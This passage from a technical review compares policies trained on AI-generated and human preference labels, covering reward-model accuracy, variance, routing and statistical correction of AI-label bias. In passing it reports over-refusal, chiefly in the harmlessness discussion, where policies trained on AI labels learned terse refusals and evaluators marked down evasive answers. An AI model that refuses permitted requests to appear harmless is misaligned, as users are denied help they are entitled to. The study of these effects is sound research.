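| Task | Measure | Result | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | AI labels beat the baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries | Human labels beat the baseline | 73% | 61% |
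| Summaries | AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness | AI labels beat the baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness | Human labels beat the baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness | AI labels beat human labels | 52% | 50% |
| Harmlessness | Harmless responses, baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Harmlessness | Harmless responses, human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Harmlessness | Harmless responses, AI labels | 88% | 91% |

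On summaries and helpfulness, the differences between the two kinds of label were not statistically significant, but this doesn't prove the policies were equally good. A comparison on 500 prompts, for example, would usually miss a true split of 53 to 47. On harmlessness, AI labels did significantly better.

Length explains more than half of the improvement in summaries. The two trained policies wrote summaries averaging 164 and 161 characters, while the baseline's averaged 132. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts which summary wins from the ratio of the two lengths, then used its prediction for equal lengths. The correction may remove too much, because a longer summary can cover more of the post. But it affects the results for both kinds of label about equally, so it doesn't change the comparison between them.

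The researchers also read the summaries side by side. The policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age that was not in the post. The policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences, or ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post contained no such question. In a blind test on 70 examples, raters found no significant difference between the two policies' summaries in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

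Lee and colleagues briefly report results on a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, which consists of Reddit answers ranked by users' votes. After the length correction, neither the policy trained on human labels nor the one trained on AI labels was meaningfully better than the baseline. The match between human and AI labels therefore comes only from the tasks on which preference training worked.

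### A smaller labeller, and scores without a reward model

The largest PaLM 2 model is much more capable than the smallest, so the policy might have improved only because its labels came from a better model. Lee and colleagues tested this on summaries by using the smallest model as the labeller. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the largest model's labels. The difference was not quite significant ($p = 0.07$), and both figures were 59% after correction for length.

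Another experiment tested direct scoring, which uses the labeller's scores from 1 to 10 as the reward, without a reward model. With the smallest model as the labeller, raters preferred the new summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time. They preferred the new summaries to those from the policy trained on the same labeller's preference labels 60% of the time, or 56% after the length correction.

Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons. A reward model is an imperfect copy of the labeller, and it becomes stale as the policy changes because it was trained on the starting policy's responses. The smallest model's strong position bias is another possible reason, because scoring each response separately avoids it. Averaging over both orders would have turned many of that model's pairwise labels into near-ties, from which a reward model learns very little.

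On helpfulness, direct scoring beat the baseline 66% of the time, with the same model serving as labeller and starting policy. No stronger model was involved, so the policy must have improved by using judgement that the model already had. According to *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should train models for self-consistency, this works only if good responses are easier for the model to verify than to generate.

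### Less accurate reward models, equally good policies

Lee and colleagues tested their reward models on held-out human labels, and on every task the one trained on human labels was more accurate:

| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% |

On helpfulness, the two policies performed equally well despite an eight-point gap in accuracy between their reward models. On harmlessness, the policy trained with the less accurate reward model was clearly better.

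The summary experiments contain a second puzzle. Lee and colleagues trained a policy on labels from the short prompt without reasoning and compared it with one trained on labels from the long prompt with chain of thought. Here are all their summary policies that used a reward model and a single source of labels:

| Source of labels | Agreement with people | Reward model accuracy | Win rate over baseline | Corrected for length |
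|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labellers | – | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |
| Largest PaLM 2, long prompt with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| Largest PaLM 2, short prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| Smallest PaLM 2, long prompt with reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

The reward model trained on the short prompt's labels was almost as accurate as the one trained on human labels, but the policy trained with it had the lowest win rate. In a direct comparison, raters preferred the policy trained on the long prompt's labels 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length.

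Lee and colleagues expected labels that agreed more with human labels to train better policies. Their comparison of two prompts fit that expectation, but the smallest labeller's agreement was 15 points below the largest model's, and the policy trained on its labels did nearly as well. The researchers note that two or three policies can't establish a relationship.

Chance may account for some of this. Google tested the long prompt's labels in two experiments. Their win rate over the baseline was 71% in one and 67% in the other, or 59% and 63% after correcting for length. For human labels, the corrected rate was 61% in one experiment and 67% in another. Results therefore moved by four to six points when an evaluation was repeated, more than the two points that separate human and AI labels in the main comparison. But chance is unlikely to explain the eight-point accuracy gap on helpfulness.

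#### The held-out labels favour human labels

The human-label reward model is more accurate partly because it is tested on labels from the same pool as its training labels. What it learned about those labellers' habits won't help a policy please new raters.

Wu found some evidence that outsiders don't share the HH-RLHF workers' preferences. Fifty new participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time. But these participants may not have been very careful. When Wu secretly swapped in the response they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it, they failed to notice the swap 91% of the time.

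#### The test uses other models' responses

Google measured accuracy on the original datasets, whose responses were written by other models. A reward model can do well on those responses but badly on responses from the policy it is used to train.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found that a reward model's accuracy can differ greatly between responses from the policy to be trained and responses from other models. They used a public reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human raters so that they always knew the "true" score. They then trained five reward models, varying the share of comparisons that came from their starting policy, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The reward model trained on none of the policy's responses ranked 76.2% of other models' pairs correctly but only 58.7% of the policy's own. The one trained only on the policy's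 responses ranked 63.0% of other models' pairs and 66.0% of the policy's own correctly, and training with it improved the policy more.

This could explain Google's results only if the reward model trained on AI labels generalised better to new responses than the one trained on human labels, because both learned from the same pairs. That is possible, since an AI labeller applies the same instructions to every pair, but nobody measured it.

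#### Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps

Accuracy counts how often a reward model puts two responses in the right order. It takes no account of how far apart the scores are, and reinforcement learning depends on those gaps. Razin and colleagues measure them with reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big]$$

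If the reward variance is low, nearly all the policy's responses get about the same reward, so training has little basis for favouring one over another. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $\mathrm{Var}[r]^{-1/3}$. Halving every gap between rewards cuts the variance to a quarter and raises this minimum time by about 59%.

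They demonstrated the effect by compressing the true scores while keeping every response in the right order. The resulting reward model was 100% accurate, but it improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that were right about 60% to 66% of the time on the policy's responses. For the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect reward model even raised the true score faster than training on the true score itself. Across seven reward functions, the gain in true score after one pass correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. Much of that negative correlation is due to the deliberately compressed model. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

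The same mechanism might have helped Google's AI labels. Suppose human raters choose the better of two kinds of response 75% of the time. A reward model fitted to their labels learns a reward gap of 1.10 between the two kinds. If an AI labeller gives the better kind a probability of 0.9, the gap is 2.20. Doubling all the gaps has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty weight. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review, describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the opposite. This is too simple, because people share biases too, but less noise would produce larger gaps. Wu's experiments support the link between noise and gap size. Reversing 16% of HH-RLHF labels at random halved a small reward model's average gap, and a larger model's gap halved when 33% were reversed.

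Variance could also explain the difference between the two prompts. Chain of thought makes soft labels more extreme, so training on the long prompt's labels probably produced larger gaps than training on the short prompt's. The policy trained with the long prompt's labels would then move further from its starting point in the same number of steps. The length correction narrowed this policy's lead over the short-prompt policy, so its summaries were probably longer, as we would expect if it had moved further.

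#### Less accurate models fail later

The reward model's accuracy matters more as training continues. In the experiments of Razin and colleagues, gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner than gains from the true score, and longer training could reverse them. Google's researchers chose a good checkpoint from each run, so their results would not reflect any decline later in training.

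*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that training with moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than training with the most accurate ones. Developers still have reason to aim for accuracy. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal when it is used only to pick the best of several finished responses, with no further training of the language model.

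Small differences in accuracy can also hide serious damage. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. With half the labels reversed, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 responses was no better than choosing at random, yet the faulty reward model's scores for the chosen responses kept rising as the number of responses grew. Wu judged the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the result measures agreement with those labels.

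#### Telling the explanations apart

Google already had most of what it would take to decide between these accounts. Each one predicts a different result:

| If the explanation is right | Then this should happen |
|---|---|
| Human-label reward models learned the original labellers' habits | The accuracy gap shrinks when new raters label the same pairs |
| AI labels carry over better to new responses | The gap shrinks or reverses on pairs written by the policy |
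| AI labels create larger score gaps | Rescaling both reward models to equal variance gives human labels the advantage |
| Early stopping hides the cost of low accuracy | The policy trained on AI labels gets worse sooner in longer runs |
| The differences are mostly chance | Several training runs per label set give overlapping results |

The variance test would take the least work. Anyone with the two reward models could score a few thousand of the starting policy's responses and compare the spread of the two sets of scores, without collecting new labels.

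### The comparison in *Constitutional AI*

In Anthropic's experiment, AI labels replaced human labels only for harmlessness, while the comparison policies were trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 checkpoints, and used them to calculate Elo ratings. At a given level of helpfulness, the policies trained with AI labels were more harmless than the comparison policies. Having the AI labeller reason before choosing a response made the resulting policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

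This result is harder to interpret because the policies started from different models, and because Anthropic told the evaluators to penalise evasiveness, which the human training labels had rewarded. Anthropic had also changed its workforce, using workers from Surge AI for the evaluation.

Anthropic's data allow a partial test of how much the instructions mattered. Late in training, evaluators began to score the policy trained on human labels lower on harmlessness. Bai and colleagues suspected that it was becoming more evasive. They also used a model that predicts how harmful a response is on a scale from 0 to 4. This model was trained on crowdworkers' ratings of how far they had succeeded in getting an assistant to say something harmful, so a flat refusal should get a low score. On 64 difficult prompts, with 256 responses to each, the same policy's harmfulness score fell as training went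 on.

If a policy becomes less harmful but evaluators rate its harmlessness lower, they are probably marking it down for evasiveness. Part of the advantage Anthropic reported for AI labels must therefore come from the change in evaluation standards. We can't tell how large that part is because the evaluators never judged the policies under the old instructions.

In Google's harmlessness experiment, raters marked each response as harmful or harmless, and a flat refusal would normally count as harmless. This should have helped a policy trained on labels that favour evasive answers, but the policy trained on AI labels still had more responses rated harmless (88%, against 76% for the policy trained on human labels). So AI labels can improve harmlessness even when evaluators don't penalise evasive answers. But a policy that refused everything would score close to 100% on this measure, and Lee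 and colleagues didn't report how helpful their harmless policies were.

Anthropic's policy was almost never evasive, apparently because of its written principles and its training on self-corrected answers. But other AI labellers can reward curt refusals. In a 2025 experiment by He and colleagues, policies trained for harmlessness on AI labels wrote responses averaging about 45 characters, roughly the length of "I'm sorry, but I can't help you with that." The policy trained on human labels averaged 115 characters.

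The cleanest evidence in *Constitutional AI* for the value of AI labels comes from comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning, without human harmlessness labels. The starting model had been trained on self-corrected answers, and reinforcement learning with AI labels made it significantly more harmless under the same evaluation instructions. This shows that the AI labels helped, but not whether new human labels, collected under the new instructions, would have helped more.

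### Imitating a stronger model instead

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether a strong model works better as a teacher, which writes responses for another model to imitate, or as a critic, which supplies preference labels.

Many public RLAIF recipes first trained the policy to imitate responses from GPT-3.5, then trained it on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues reproduced this with prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. They used 10% of the prompts for imitation and the rest for DPO on AI-labelled pairs, because imitating more examples hardly helped. An AI evaluator then compared each policy with an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions.

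Training on AI labels after imitating GPT-3.5's responses improved the win rate by more than ten percentage points for most models. But imitating GPT-4's responses alone did as well or better for every model tested. When GPT-4 both wrote the responses to imitate and supplied the labels, preference training added little or nothing, and the same was true of Claude. Much of the apparent benefit of AI labels in these recipes came from using a stronger model for the labels than for the responses.

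Sharma and colleagues explain this with a simulation in which a policy chooses among 100 actions of known quality. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's choices, while another learns from 500,000 perfectly labelled pairs of the student's choices. Imitation works better because the student almost never chooses actions as good as the teacher's, and a preference label can only favour one of the two actions in a pair. Training on the labels could work better if some of the student's choices were above the teacher's usual level.

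The real experiments gave preference training an extra advantage because one response in each pair came from the teacher. The critic was also the evaluator and used the same prompt in both roles, so the policy trained on its labels was trained on the same criteria that the test used. Sharma and colleagues therefore considered their test favourable to RLAIF. The test was also biased in the other direction, because GPT-4 was judging policies that had learned to write like GPT-4, and the family preferences described earlier suggest that this would raise those policies' scores. Finding out which bias was larger would require human evaluators.

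The critique doesn't compare AI labels with human labels, and Sharma and colleagues warn against applying it to RLHF. Human contractors may not put much effort into writing thousands of good answers, but they can still recognise a good answer, so their preference labels can train a model to write better than they do. A strong language model, by contrast, can easily write a detailed answer. This may even cost less than labelling, which requires reading two responses as well as the prompt.

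Google's main experiment is open to the same objection. The largest PaLM 2 model labelled summaries for the smallest, and Lee and colleagues didn't test a small model trained to imitate the largest one's summaries. Imitation alone might have produced much of the 71% win rate. It can't explain the helpfulness result in which the labeller and the starting policy were the same model, because there was no stronger model to imitate. AI labels can apparently improve a policy by using the model's own judgement as well as by transferring a stronger model's standards, and imitation is a simpler substitute only for the transfer.

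### Changing only the labels

The simplest controlled test changes only the labels and keeps the prompts, responses and training method the same. Tao and Li (2024) ran this test on HH-RLHF in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on part of the human-labelled data and used it to label the remaining pairs. They then trained larger policies with DPO, either on these AI labels or on the original human labels for the same pairs.

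AI labels and human labels worked about equally well for training policies with 1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters. A separate reward model gave higher scores to Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 billion parameters when they were trained on the small labeller's labels than when they were trained on human labels. In GPT-4's comparisons on 100 prompts, each kind of policy won about half the time, with a standard error of five percentage points.

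When labelling models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters were first trained on the human labels, their labels produced similar policies. GPT-4, given only Google's prompt, did slightly worse than the smallest of these models in some tests.

The 125-million-parameter model doesn't have better judgement than GPT-4, but it was trained on the HH-RLHF workers' labels. As with Anthropic's preference model, training on many labels probably averaged out some of their noise. In the researchers' analysis, when the model disagreed with a human label, its choice was the better response nearly half the time. Its labels are therefore best understood as human labels with some of the noise removed. The evaluation may also have favoured them, because a reward model trained on similar human preferences would score responses by the same standards.

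Comparisons between two AI labellers also suggest that training a labeller for the task can matter more than its general ability. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained to judge. A policy trained with DPO on that model's labels scored higher on AlignBench, a test of chat models, than one trained on GPT-4o's labels.

### Online labels and online scores

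Human labels usually come as a fixed dataset, but an AI labeller can judge new responses as the policy writes them. He and colleagues compared the two approaches using a Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters as the policy and one with 72 billion as the labeller. GPT-4-Turbo judged each policy's responses against the starting model's. The table gives the win rate and average response length in characters for each policy's best checkpoint.

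| Training method | Labels | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Human preferences | 67.2% (160) | 81.3% (275) | 77.9% (115) |
| Online DPO | AI preferences | 78.5% (207) | 89.8% (654) | 83.6% (45) |
| RLOO, a reinforcement learning method | AI scores | 80.2% (162) | 88.3% (379) | 84.6% (49) |
| PPO, a reinforcement learning method | AI scores | 65.9% (146) | 72.9% (185) | 82.2% (29) |
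| Direct advantage regression | AI scores | 98.3% (250) | 92.7% (362) | 85.8% (51) |

Most of the policies trained on AI feedback beat the one trained on human labels. However, the experiment changed both the labeller and the responses being labelled. The AI judged the policy's latest responses, while the people had judged other models' responses years earlier. Human labels on new responses might have worked just as well. An advantage of AI labellers is that they make fresh labels affordable, but the experiment provides little evidence about whose judgement is better.

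Length explains some of the results. With online AI preferences, helpful responses grew to more than twice the length of those from the policy trained on human labels. But length can't explain RLOO's result on summaries, because its summaries won 80.2% of the time and were on average only two characters longer than those that won 67.2% of the time.

The training method can matter as much as the labels. On summaries and helpfulness, PPO with AI scores did worse than ordinary DPO with old human labels.

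He and colleagues argue that scores are better than preferences because they contain more information. Methods that used scores needed three to five times fewer annotations than the online preference methods, and the scores also agreed with people more often, as described earlier. Their own method, direct advantage regression, has the policy imitate its own responses, with more weight on the better ones. Each response gets the weight

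$$w = \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_t}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}} \exp\!\left(\frac{A}{\alpha+\beta}\right).$$

Here $A$ is the response's score minus the average for that prompt, rescaled to a standard deviation of about 1, and $\pi_t$ is the current policy. The first factor reduces the weight of responses that have become much more likely than they were at the start. The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how closely the policy stays to the starting model and to its current version.

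The exact scores may matter less than this suggests. In the helpfulness tests, the best settings were $\alpha+\beta = 0.05$ and a maximum weight of 20. Leaving the first factor aside, a response reaches that maximum when $A = 0.05 \times \ln 20 = 0.15$. A response 0.15 standard deviations above average therefore counts as much as one two standard deviations above, while one 0.15 below average gets a weight of only 0.05. The method mostly sorts responses into better and worse than average. Its advantage may come largely from judging several new responses together, which a labeller could also do by ranking them.

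### How far to trust AI evaluators

Google and Anthropic had people judge their policies. Sharma et al., Tao et al. and He et al. used language models and reward models as judges, so their results depend on whether these models pick the policy that people would.

The 200-response check described earlier for *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* is small but encouraging. The two researchers preferred the trained policy 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, and GPT-5-nano preferred it 68.5% of the time. GPT-5-nano disagreed with each researcher on some responses, but the disagreements went in both directions about equally often, so the totals were close.

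*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a blind comparison of a policy before and after reinforcement learning. The majority vote of four AI judges favoured the trained policy in 63.3% of cases and the original in 13.3%. The human majority favoured the trained policy in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%, and called the rest ties. With ties excluded, the trained policy won 83% of the time with the AI judges and 85% with the human raters. The human raters weren't experts, and the researchers treated the test as a rough check.

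Both checks compare a trained policy with a plain alternative. Comparing a policy trained on AI labels with one trained on human labels is harder, because an AI evaluator may share the AI labeller's biases and so favour the policy trained on its labels. A higher rating from an AI evaluator is therefore weak evidence that AI labels are better, unless people confirm the result on a sample.

### What older and smaller models can tell us

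The percentages from 2022 to 2024 don't transfer to current models. Google's baseline gave harmful responses to 36% of the harmlessness prompts, so any reasonable labels had a lot of room to help. Labellers have changed as well. *RightDiff* (2026) describes training data annotated by Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which lists the differences between two responses, writes a rubric for the pair, checks each criterion and gives a verdict. The researchers discard any annotation whose verdict contradicts the existing label, so even this labeller adds reasons to earlier labels rather than replacing them.

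Better AI labellers should help most on tasks where a response can be right or wrong, because their agreement with reference labels has risen most there. For tone or advice, Google's finding that human and AI labels train similar policies may therefore still roughly hold, but agreement rates alone are not enough to show this.

The mechanisms behind these results are more likely to apply to other setups than the exact numbers are. A label on two poor responses can't teach a model to write something that neither response contains, however large the labeller is. Reinforcement learning still needs differences between the scores of responses, and a reward model still has to score the policy's own responses accurately.

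Experiments in which the labeller and the policy are equally capable have become more relevant. A company training a small model can still use a larger one as the labeller, though it should test whether training the small model to imitate the larger one would work as well. A company training the world's strongest model has no better model to use. Its situation is closer to Google's test with one model in both roles, but that test covered only helpfulness and used a model that is now very weak.

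Results for one policy may not hold for another, even among models of the same generation. Sharma and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Llama, on their own AI-labelled preference data and on each other's. Mistral won 71.1% of its comparisons after training on its own data and 68.5% after training on Llama's. Llama won 45.0% with its own data and only 47.6% with Mistral's. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model for one starting policy was often not the best for another, because a reward model that separates one policy's responses well can give nearly equal scores to another's. A developer choosing between two sources of labels therefore has to train the intended policy on both, at least on a small scale.

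## Combining human and AI labels: routing, statistical correction and published practice

A developer with both human and AI labels can train on them together. Lee and colleagues tried this for summaries and saw no improvement. They sampled summaries from the starting model and from the policy trained on human labels, had the largest PaLM 2 model label them, and trained a new reward model on both sets of labels. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 71% of the time, against 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the two policies were compared directly, raters preferred the one trained on both sets of labels 48% of the time. After correction for length, the three figures were 61%, 67% and 46%.

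These numbers don't show that the AI labels did harm, because the corrected win rate for human labels alone varied by as much between Google's evaluations.

Lee and colleagues suggested two designs that might work better. One trains on AI labels first, then collects human labels on the improved policy's responses. The other adds far more AI labels than human ones, since they are cheap. This is risky if the labeller has a systematic bias. The labeller in the earlier example favours the shorter response in 45% of pairs, while careful raters favour it in 60%. With equal numbers of human and AI labels, the shorter response wins 52.5% of the pooled comparisons, and the reward model still learns a slight preference for brevity. With ten AI labels for every human one, it wins 46%, and the reward model learns to prefer length. Because pooling averages the two standards, later researchers have looked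 for better uses of the human labels.

### Routing comparisons to people or to a model

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* used human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. Routing instead chooses between human and AI labels separately for each comparison. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a router by learning how the mix of labels in a dataset affects the reward model trained on it.

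This required comparisons with both kinds of label, so they made MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with prompts from public sources. Four crowdworkers and GPT-4 labelled each pair. Since every pair can take either its human label or its AI label, 10,000 pairs allow $2^{10{,}000}$ different datasets, far too many to train a reward model on each.

The researchers instead trained reward models on some of the mixes and scored them on RewardBench. They then fitted a formula that predicts the score from a description of the mix. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, a post for Ai2, explains that the description is a set of counts: how many of the comparisons sent to people have a long prompt, how many have two very similar responses, and so on. The formula is a quadratic regression, which has the general form

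$$\hat{s} = a + \sum_i b_i n_i + \sum_{i \le j} c_{ij}\, n_i n_j,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of human-labelled comparisons with feature $i$. The squared terms allow human labels to help up to a point and then stop helping. Suppose, with invented coefficients, that human labels on one kind of prompt contribute $0.004n - 0.000001n^2$ points. Then 500 of them add 1.75 points and 2,000 add 4 points, but 4,000 add nothing. A formula without squared terms would always recommend sending either all such prompts to people or none of them.

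In the last step, a program generates many candidate mixes, predicts a score for each and keeps the best one. The developer trains a reward model on that mix only after this search.

The chosen mix beat both the all-human and the all-AI labels by 7% to 13% on RewardBench. On MultiPref, a mix with human labels for about 37% of the pairs outperformed a fully human-labelled dataset. Miranda found similar patterns on the existing datasets HelpSteer2, ChatArena and AlpacaFarm.

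Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity, measured by how many goals or constraints the user sets, and on prompts that raise moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests this may be because a model can handle the simple cases by itself, while the hardest cases may be at least as difficult for people as for the model. If so, a developer who sends the most difficult comparisons to people wastes some of the budget.

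The gain on RewardBench probably overstates the benefit, because Miranda and colleagues fitted the formula to RewardBench scores and then chose the mix it predicted would score highest. When they used the reward models to pick the best of several sampled responses on other benchmarks, the mix was only 2% to 3% better. Neither test involved training a policy on the labels, and the training experiments described earlier showed that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of how good the resulting policy will be.

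Building the router also costs money, because fitting its formula requires a large set of comparisons labelled by both humans and AI. At a dollar per label, MultiPref's human labels alone would cost about $40,000. The method saves money only if a developer can reuse the formula on new data. Miranda and colleagues report that the formula generalizes to datasets it was not fitted to.

### Routing when people disagree

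In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained policies on routed labels. Their AI labeller, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, reads a person's profile and predicts which of two responses that person would prefer. It predicts some people's preferences more accurately than others', so researchers with a limited budget of human labels have to choose whose preferences to ask about.

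They estimate how wrong each AI label is likely to be by consulting three stronger models. If the labeller gives the first response a probability $\hat p$ and the other models give it $\hat\mu$ on average, the expected squared error of the label is

$$s = \hat\mu\,(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat\mu)\,\hat p^2.$$

When the labeller gives 0.9 and the other models average 0.3, the expected error is 0.57. When all four models give 0.5, it is 0.25. This rule therefore sends people the first comparison, where the labeller is confident but probably wrong. A rule that sends people the labeller's least certain cases would pick the second. This rule can't catch mistakes that all four models share.

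The method then multiplies this error by two weights. One doubles the priority of a group the developer has designated as important. The other favours people whose labels are currently poor. With the settings Ding and colleagues used, a person at 0.7 on a quality scale from 0 to 1 gets about 2.5 times the weight of a person at 0.9, and that advantage shrinks as the person's labels improve.

With true labels for 20% of the comparisons, policies trained by DPO closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. They also did better than policies trained on the same number of randomly chosen true labels. But these training experiments used synthetic preferences assigned to invented people, and the score measures how well the policy predicts those preferences, not whether people like its responses.

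### Why a router may gain so little

Suppose an AI labeller is right on 90% of comparisons and people are right on 85%, with independent errors. At least one of the two is right 98.5% of the time, so a router that always chose a correct label when there was one would gain 8.5 points over the AI alone. Sending people a random fifth of the comparisons would lower accuracy by one point. Routing improves accuracy only if people are more accurate than the AI on the comparisons they receive. If the AI is right on 70% of the routed fifth and people on 80%, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92%.

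Finding those comparisons is hard. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tests routing on safety judgements, including detecting deception, in 260 configurations. Even the routing rule that did best on the test data in each configuration averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. Routers that examined the content caught more of the model's mistakes than routers that relied on how consistently the model answered, but they also overrode more of its correct answers.

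This result and the gains in *Hybrid Preferences* can both be right, because the safety tests counted individual correct answers, while Miranda and colleagues scored a reward model trained on thousands of labels. A human label can improve such a model even when it is no more accurate than the AI label it replaces, because people's errors dilute the AI's bias if they don't share it. A developer who routes labels for training should therefore judge the router by the trained model's performance rather than the accuracy of the labels.

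### Measuring the AI's bias on a small human sample

Statistical correction keeps all the AI labels and uses a small number of human labels to estimate how far off the AI labels are. For example, an AI might label 10,000 pairs and pick the shorter response in 45% of them. People then label 200 pairs of the same kind and pick the shorter response in 122 (61%), while the AI picks it in 92 of the same 200 (46%). The AI's figure is 15 points too low on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all the pairs is 45% plus 15 points, or 60%. Pooling the 10,000 AI labels with the 200 human labels would give 45.3%.

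The human labels alone give an estimate of 61%, so the AI labels are useful only if they make that estimate more precise. If the two sources disagree on only 30 of the 200 pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the human labels alone. Matching that precision without the AI would take about 360 human labels.

The benefit disappears when AI and human labels often disagree. Strong models disagree with the HH-RLHF labels on roughly 37% of test comparisons. With that much disagreement and the same 15-point bias, the standard error would be 4.2 points, which is larger than it would be without the AI labels. A developer can avoid this by giving the AI labels less weight.

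Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to the loss that trains a policy. Write $\ell(\hat z)$ for the DPO loss on a comparison with its AI label and $\ell(z)$ for the loss with its human label. With $N$ AI-labelled comparisons and $n$ that have both labels, the corrected loss is

$$\hat L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\big[\ell(\hat z_j) - \ell(z_j)\big].$$

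The first part is ordinary training on AI labels. The second part estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss and subtracts that distortion. The bracket is zero where the AI and the person agree. The weight $w_j$ is 1 if both sets of pairs come from the same source.

For example, suppose the policy currently implies an 80% chance that the longer response is better in every pair. The loss is then 0.22 on a label that favours the longer response and 1.61 on one that favours the shorter. The AI labels favour the longer response in 55% of pairs, so their average loss is 0.85. In 15% of the human-labelled pairs, the AI chose the longer response and the person chose the shorter, so the bracketed term is $0.22 - 1.61 = -1.39$. Its average over all 200 pairs is −0.21, and subtracting it raises the loss to 1.06. Human labels that favoured the longer response in 40% of pairs would have given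 1.05 (the difference is rounding). The corrected loss is lowest when the policy gives the shorter response a 60% chance of being better, compared with 45% using the AI labels alone.

#### What has to be true

The correction uses the human labels as its reference. If the 200 human labels come from tired or unrepresentative raters, the policy moves towards those raters' preferences, and adding AI labels won't fix this.

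The pairs that people label must also represent the pairs that the AI labels. When different models wrote the two sets of responses, $w_j$ corrects for the difference by giving more weight to human-labelled pairs that are more typical of the AI-labelled set. It is the ratio of the two models' probabilities of writing the first response, multiplied by the same ratio for the second. These ratios can become extreme for long texts. If one model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 5% higher than the other does, the ratio for the whole response is about 130. The theory therefore assumes that the ratios stay within limits, which excludes cases where the AI-labelled set contains kinds of response that almost never appear in the human-labelled sample.

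Routing breaks this condition unless the developer accounts for it. If people label only the comparisons on which the AI is likely to be wrong, the measured gap will be larger than in the whole dataset, and the correction will be too large. To use both methods, a developer could record each pair's chance of being sent to people and weight the pair accordingly, or set aside a small random sample for the correction.

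Xia and colleagues also assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the policy can represent the best answer, that rewards are bounded, and that the policy isn't too flexible for the amount of data. The last two assumptions matter because, on a pair with conflicting labels, the bracket equals the gap between the policy's implied rewards for the two responses, and that gap has no natural limit. A policy that memorised those few pairs could keep lowering its loss without learning anything about people's preferences in general.

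Under these assumptions, the policy's shortfall from the best achievable one shrinks in proportion to at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat w - w\rVert,$$

where $v$ measures the policy's flexibility, $\nu$ is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree, and the last factor is the error in the estimated weights. Cutting disagreement from 40% to 10% reduces the middle term as much as collecting four times as many human labels.

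#### The experiments

Xia and colleagues mostly simulated the AI labels. They took datasets with human labels, reversed 40% of the labels at random, and restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. The table gives win rates against reference responses. The last column shows the share of the gap between the uncorrected mix and the fully correct labels that the correction closed.

| Task | Uncorrected mix | Corrected | All labels correct | Gap closed |
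|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, labels reversed at random | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| HH-RLHF dialogue, labels reversed at random | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| HH-RLHF dialogue, labels from a weak model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

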